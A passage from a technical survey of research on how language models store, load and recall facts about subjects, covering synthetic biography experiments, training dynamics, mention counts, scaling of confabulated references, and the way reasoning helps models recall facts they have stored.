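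"Unloaded" may also understate the problem with these facts. The model seems to have stored Forger's employer as the end of a particular text, with hardly any link to her name. If so, processing her name better would not help, because the weights don't connect it to the employer.

### Help from better-covered people

A model may not need varied text about everyone. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a training set in which everyone else had only one. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the others rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the model now tied the others' attributes more directly to their names.

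The model apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to store facts under names, and it did the same for people with a single biography. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead of these biographies didn't have this effect, so the format mattered. Mixing the questions about half of the people into the original training also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on the other half even with one biography each.

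The celebrity result makes the worst case less likely in real models. Web text covers famous people in many wordings, so a large model has probably learned to tie facts to names. The failure could still occur for an obscure person if many websites copy the same short biography, or if text about that person has an unusual form. These are inferences, since the experiments used small models and repeated each biography hundreds of times.

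### How recall develops during training

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues used similar biographies to follow a 44-million-parameter model through training. They generated a new text each time a person appeared, and tested the model on sentence patterns that training had never used for that person.

The model first learned how common each attribute is. Its loss then stopped improving for a long time, at the level of an ideal model that has learned these frequencies but nothing about individuals:

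baseline loss = − Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of people with attribute a. If 200 birth cities are equally common, such a model gives each city a probability of 1/200, and its loss is log 200, or about 5.3. The real model began to learn which attributes belong to whom only after this plateau, which lasted longer when the data included more people.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention. When a model predicts an attribute wrongly, training can correct what the MLP layers store at the name only if attention connects the name to the position where the model predicts the answer. To test this, they trained a new model that used the attention weights of an already trained one. When those weights came from after the trained model's plateau, the new model had no plateau.

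This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that, in Pythia checkpoints, early MLP layers learned to promote right answers before the upper attention heads began to select them. The results may be compatible, because Zucchet and colleagues measured where the heads attend, while Yu and colleagues measured which answers the heads favour. Heads could first learn to attend to names, then learn to select the right attribute only once the MLP layers supply it.

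The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others in the training set, which may partly explain the celebrity effect. But the model also learned more slowly about the people who appeared least, so the most even distribution was best once the model could recall facts at all.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who were not in the training data, so it lacked every fact about them. As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it began to give confident wrong answers about these unseen people, although it was less confident than about people it had learned about. A missing fact therefore doesn't always lead to a typical answer for the relation. An unfamiliar name may share tokens with familiar names and lead the model to recall some of those people's attributes, but they did not test this.

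A model can lose facts it has stored. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, its accuracy on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention showed the same collapse, which suggests that new facts overwrote old ones in the MLP layers. In Gottesman and Geva's fine-tuning experiment on Llama-2, by contrast, most of the lost facts were still available in the subject's vector. They trained on one subject at a time, which may have done less damage to the MLP layers.

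### Counting mentions in real text

The oldest evidence from real training data comes from counting training documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that models answer a question more accurately when more training documents mention the subjects in the question and answer. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced the PopQA questions, found that models recall facts reliably only for popular subjects.

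Counting mentions is difficult because texts often refer to a subject indirectly. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled 400 million mentions of more than 7 million subjects. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team and also cover phrases such as "the team".

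The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer was the best predictor of the largest model's accuracy on PopQA, ahead of page views and the number of passages that mention the subject. How often a model has read a particular fact therefore seems to matter more than how well known the subject is. This supports the idea that a famous footballer's vector could encode many sports facts and still lack his mother's name.

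Larger models did better mainly on facts with at least 100 such passages. Size made little difference for facts with fewer. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, so this may not hold for much larger ones.

How a text refers to a subject may also matter. Among facts that occur in more than ten passages, the correctly answered ones had a somewhat higher share of mentions that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. The difference was largest for facts with more than 1,000 passages. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result on replacing pronouns with names, but the finding here is only a correlation, and other differences between the facts could explain it.

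These counts can't distinguish missing facts from unloaded ones, because they relate training text to answers and don't measure the model's processing at the subject's name. The LMEnt models would suit a closer test. If no passage mentions both the subject and the answer, the model has almost certainly not learned the fact. Researchers could compare the subject's vectors in such cases with those for facts that an earlier checkpoint got right and a later one got wrong. If a probe trained on one attribute still found the right answer in the later checkpoint's vectors, the model's mistake would be an extraction error.

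### Model size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined the effects of model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. An automated system checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Together these checks gave a quality score from 0 to 1.

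The formula comes from 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families:

quality = sigmoid( 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19 )

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a public index, a rough measure of how often the topic appears in training data. The formula gives these scores:

| | 100 works on the topic | 1,000,000 works on the topic |
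|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.81 |

Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality across models and topics, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, which has only 32 works. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but either figure is many times the size of the largest model they tested.

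Their explanation starts from the idea that a network stores more facts than it has dimensions. The vectors for different facts must then overlap, so reading one fact also picks up some of the others:

readout of fact i = vᵢ · vᵢ + Σ vᵢ · vⱼ

The first term is the signal from the fact itself, and the sum, over all other facts j, is interference. If the vectors point in nearly random directions in N dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√N. That is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. The signal grows with f, the number of times the fact appears in training, and the model recalls the fact if

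f^b > 1/√N

where b is a positive constant. More training text strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less interference. A rare fact in a small model is lost in the noise.

If this is right, missing and unloaded facts aren't separate categories. The weights could store a rare fact so weakly that the model can't recall it from the name alone but can when a longer passage supports it. This is an inference, since Smith and colleagues tested only one kind of prompt.

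The evidence for the account is indirect. Smith and colleagues say that it inspired the formula but that the data don't favor it over other explanations. They measured neither the overlap between facts nor the models' training data. The number of works on a topic reflects both how many different references exist and how often each one appears. The prompts named topics rather than individual subjects, so the results don't directly concern the vector at a subject's name.

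The wrong answers do resemble those of a model with little specific information to use. Qwen3 8B's references included the author name "Smith" for all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B listed the same 1971 book in eight of its nine political science references, with different years. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B referenced correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model recalled less prominent papers.

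### Facts that models can complete but not recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested directly whether models have stored the facts they get wrong. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models two kinds of task:

- To test storage, they gave the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. The model had to continue the text, or answer a question placed after it. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were correct.
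- To test recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two asked for the answer, and two gave the answer and asked for the subject. The fact counted as recalled only if the model got more than half of its answers right on every question.

One example is the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the band Love and Money. The direct question is who the bassist was, and the reverse question is which band he formed with three former members of Friends Again.

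Among the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, 95% to 98% of the facts counted as stored. Calderon and colleagues report that these models nevertheless failed to recall 25% to 33% of all the facts without reasoning. The picture is different for smaller models:

| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled directly | Recalled directly | Share of stored facts recalled directly |
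|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 25.8% | 72.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 33.7% | 61.6% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.6% | 40.2% | 36.2% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.2% | 40.2% | 23.6% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1% | 32.5% | 10.4% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.7% | 13.5% | 0.9% | 6% |

(The last column is calculated from the others.)

Most of the failures of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 involve stored facts, but in Gemma 3 4B, nearly two thirds involve facts that the model could not complete even with the original text. Nearly all the internal evidence on weak enrichment comes from small models, so many of the subject vectors studied may lack the right answer because the weights don't store it.

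In the last column, the share of stored facts that the Gemma models recall rises with model size from 6% to 47%, even though the larger models have also stored facts that are probably harder to recall. This suggests that scaling improves access to stored facts, whereas Calderon and colleagues conclude that it increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve what it can access.

The gap between rare and popular facts is much larger in recall than in storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones. For a strong model, poor results on obscure subjects therefore seem to come mainly from failed recall. Cheang and colleagues also found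 that unassociated errors are concentrated among obscure subjects, but they studied smaller models, in which missing facts could explain many of these errors.

### Does the storage test enrich the subject?

We would expect these results if the name alone loads too little, but they don't show that this is the cause, because the storage test gives the model much more than the name. It includes the original text, which has a median length of 100 words and may itself enrich the subject.

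The passage about Love and Money, for example, describes the band as Scottish and names its other founders before it reaches the bassist. At each founder's name, the model can load more facts, possibly including Paterson's name. When a question after the passage repeats the band's name, the vector at that second mention can draw on everything before it, including text that came after the first mention and so couldn't affect the vector there.

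Allen-Zhu and Li's model with one fixed biography per person would have shown the same pattern in an extreme form. It could complete almost every biography but answer few questions, and they used probes to trace the problem to the name. Weak enrichment from the bare name is therefore a plausible explanation for some of the failures in large models, but this is an inference, because Calderon and colleagues examined only answers. Alternatively, the name might load the right attribute, and the passage might only help attention heads select it.

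The 25% to 33% also includes failures unrelated to the original subject. A reverse question names Bobby Paterson and asks for the band, so it depends on what the model loads for him. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts on the two direct questions alone, and about 65% when it had to get all four questions right. The direct figure is a better measure of enrichment of the original subject, and using it leaves roughly half as many failures to explain.

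Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. The wording of the question therefore doesn't seem to be the problem, and the improvement in the storage test more likely comes from the extra information than from the question's familiar phrasing.

### What reasoning adds

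When models trained to reason wrote out some reasoning before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but not recalled directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts that didn't count as stored. Rare facts gained more than popular ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. These results are good evidence that the storage test captures a real difference, and that the models had stored many of the facts they failed to recall.

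Reasoning adds new positions, where the model may mention the subject again with more context, recall related facts, or do further processing. It can't change the vector at the name in the original question, because that vector depends only on earlier text.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that both the extra processing and the related facts help. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Very long repetitions were less useful.

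The repeated sentence contains no facts and doesn't mention the subject. If Gemini works from left to right, as nearly all current language models do, this gain can't come from better enrichment at the name. It must come from later positions making better use of the vectors already computed there. Either these vectors contained the answer, which would make the original error an extraction error, or they contained enough to identify the subject, and later layers recalled the fact from that.

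The repeated sentence never worked as well as real reasoning. To test the role of related facts, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and put the rest before the question with reasoning switched off. These facts restored most of the improvement in the chance that at least one of many sampled answers was right.

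That result fits unloaded facts well, since the model gave the answer only when the name came with a few related facts. But false statements in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely, so a model with little stored about a subject may invent some context and then answer from it.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't reason in the best way for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do better. If the training also improves recall of facts that the training questions didn't cover, that would be further evidence that the weights already held those facts.

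Researchers can test this more directly with the Gemma 3 models, because they have access to the models' internal vectors. They could start with questions that a model answers correctly only after reading the Wikipedia passage, which never contains the answer. They would copy the vector at the subject's name from the question that follows the passage to the same name in the bare question. If the model then answered correctly, the bare question's original vector must have lacked something that the passage helped to load. If the model still answered wrongly, the passage was probably helping somewhere other than at the name.
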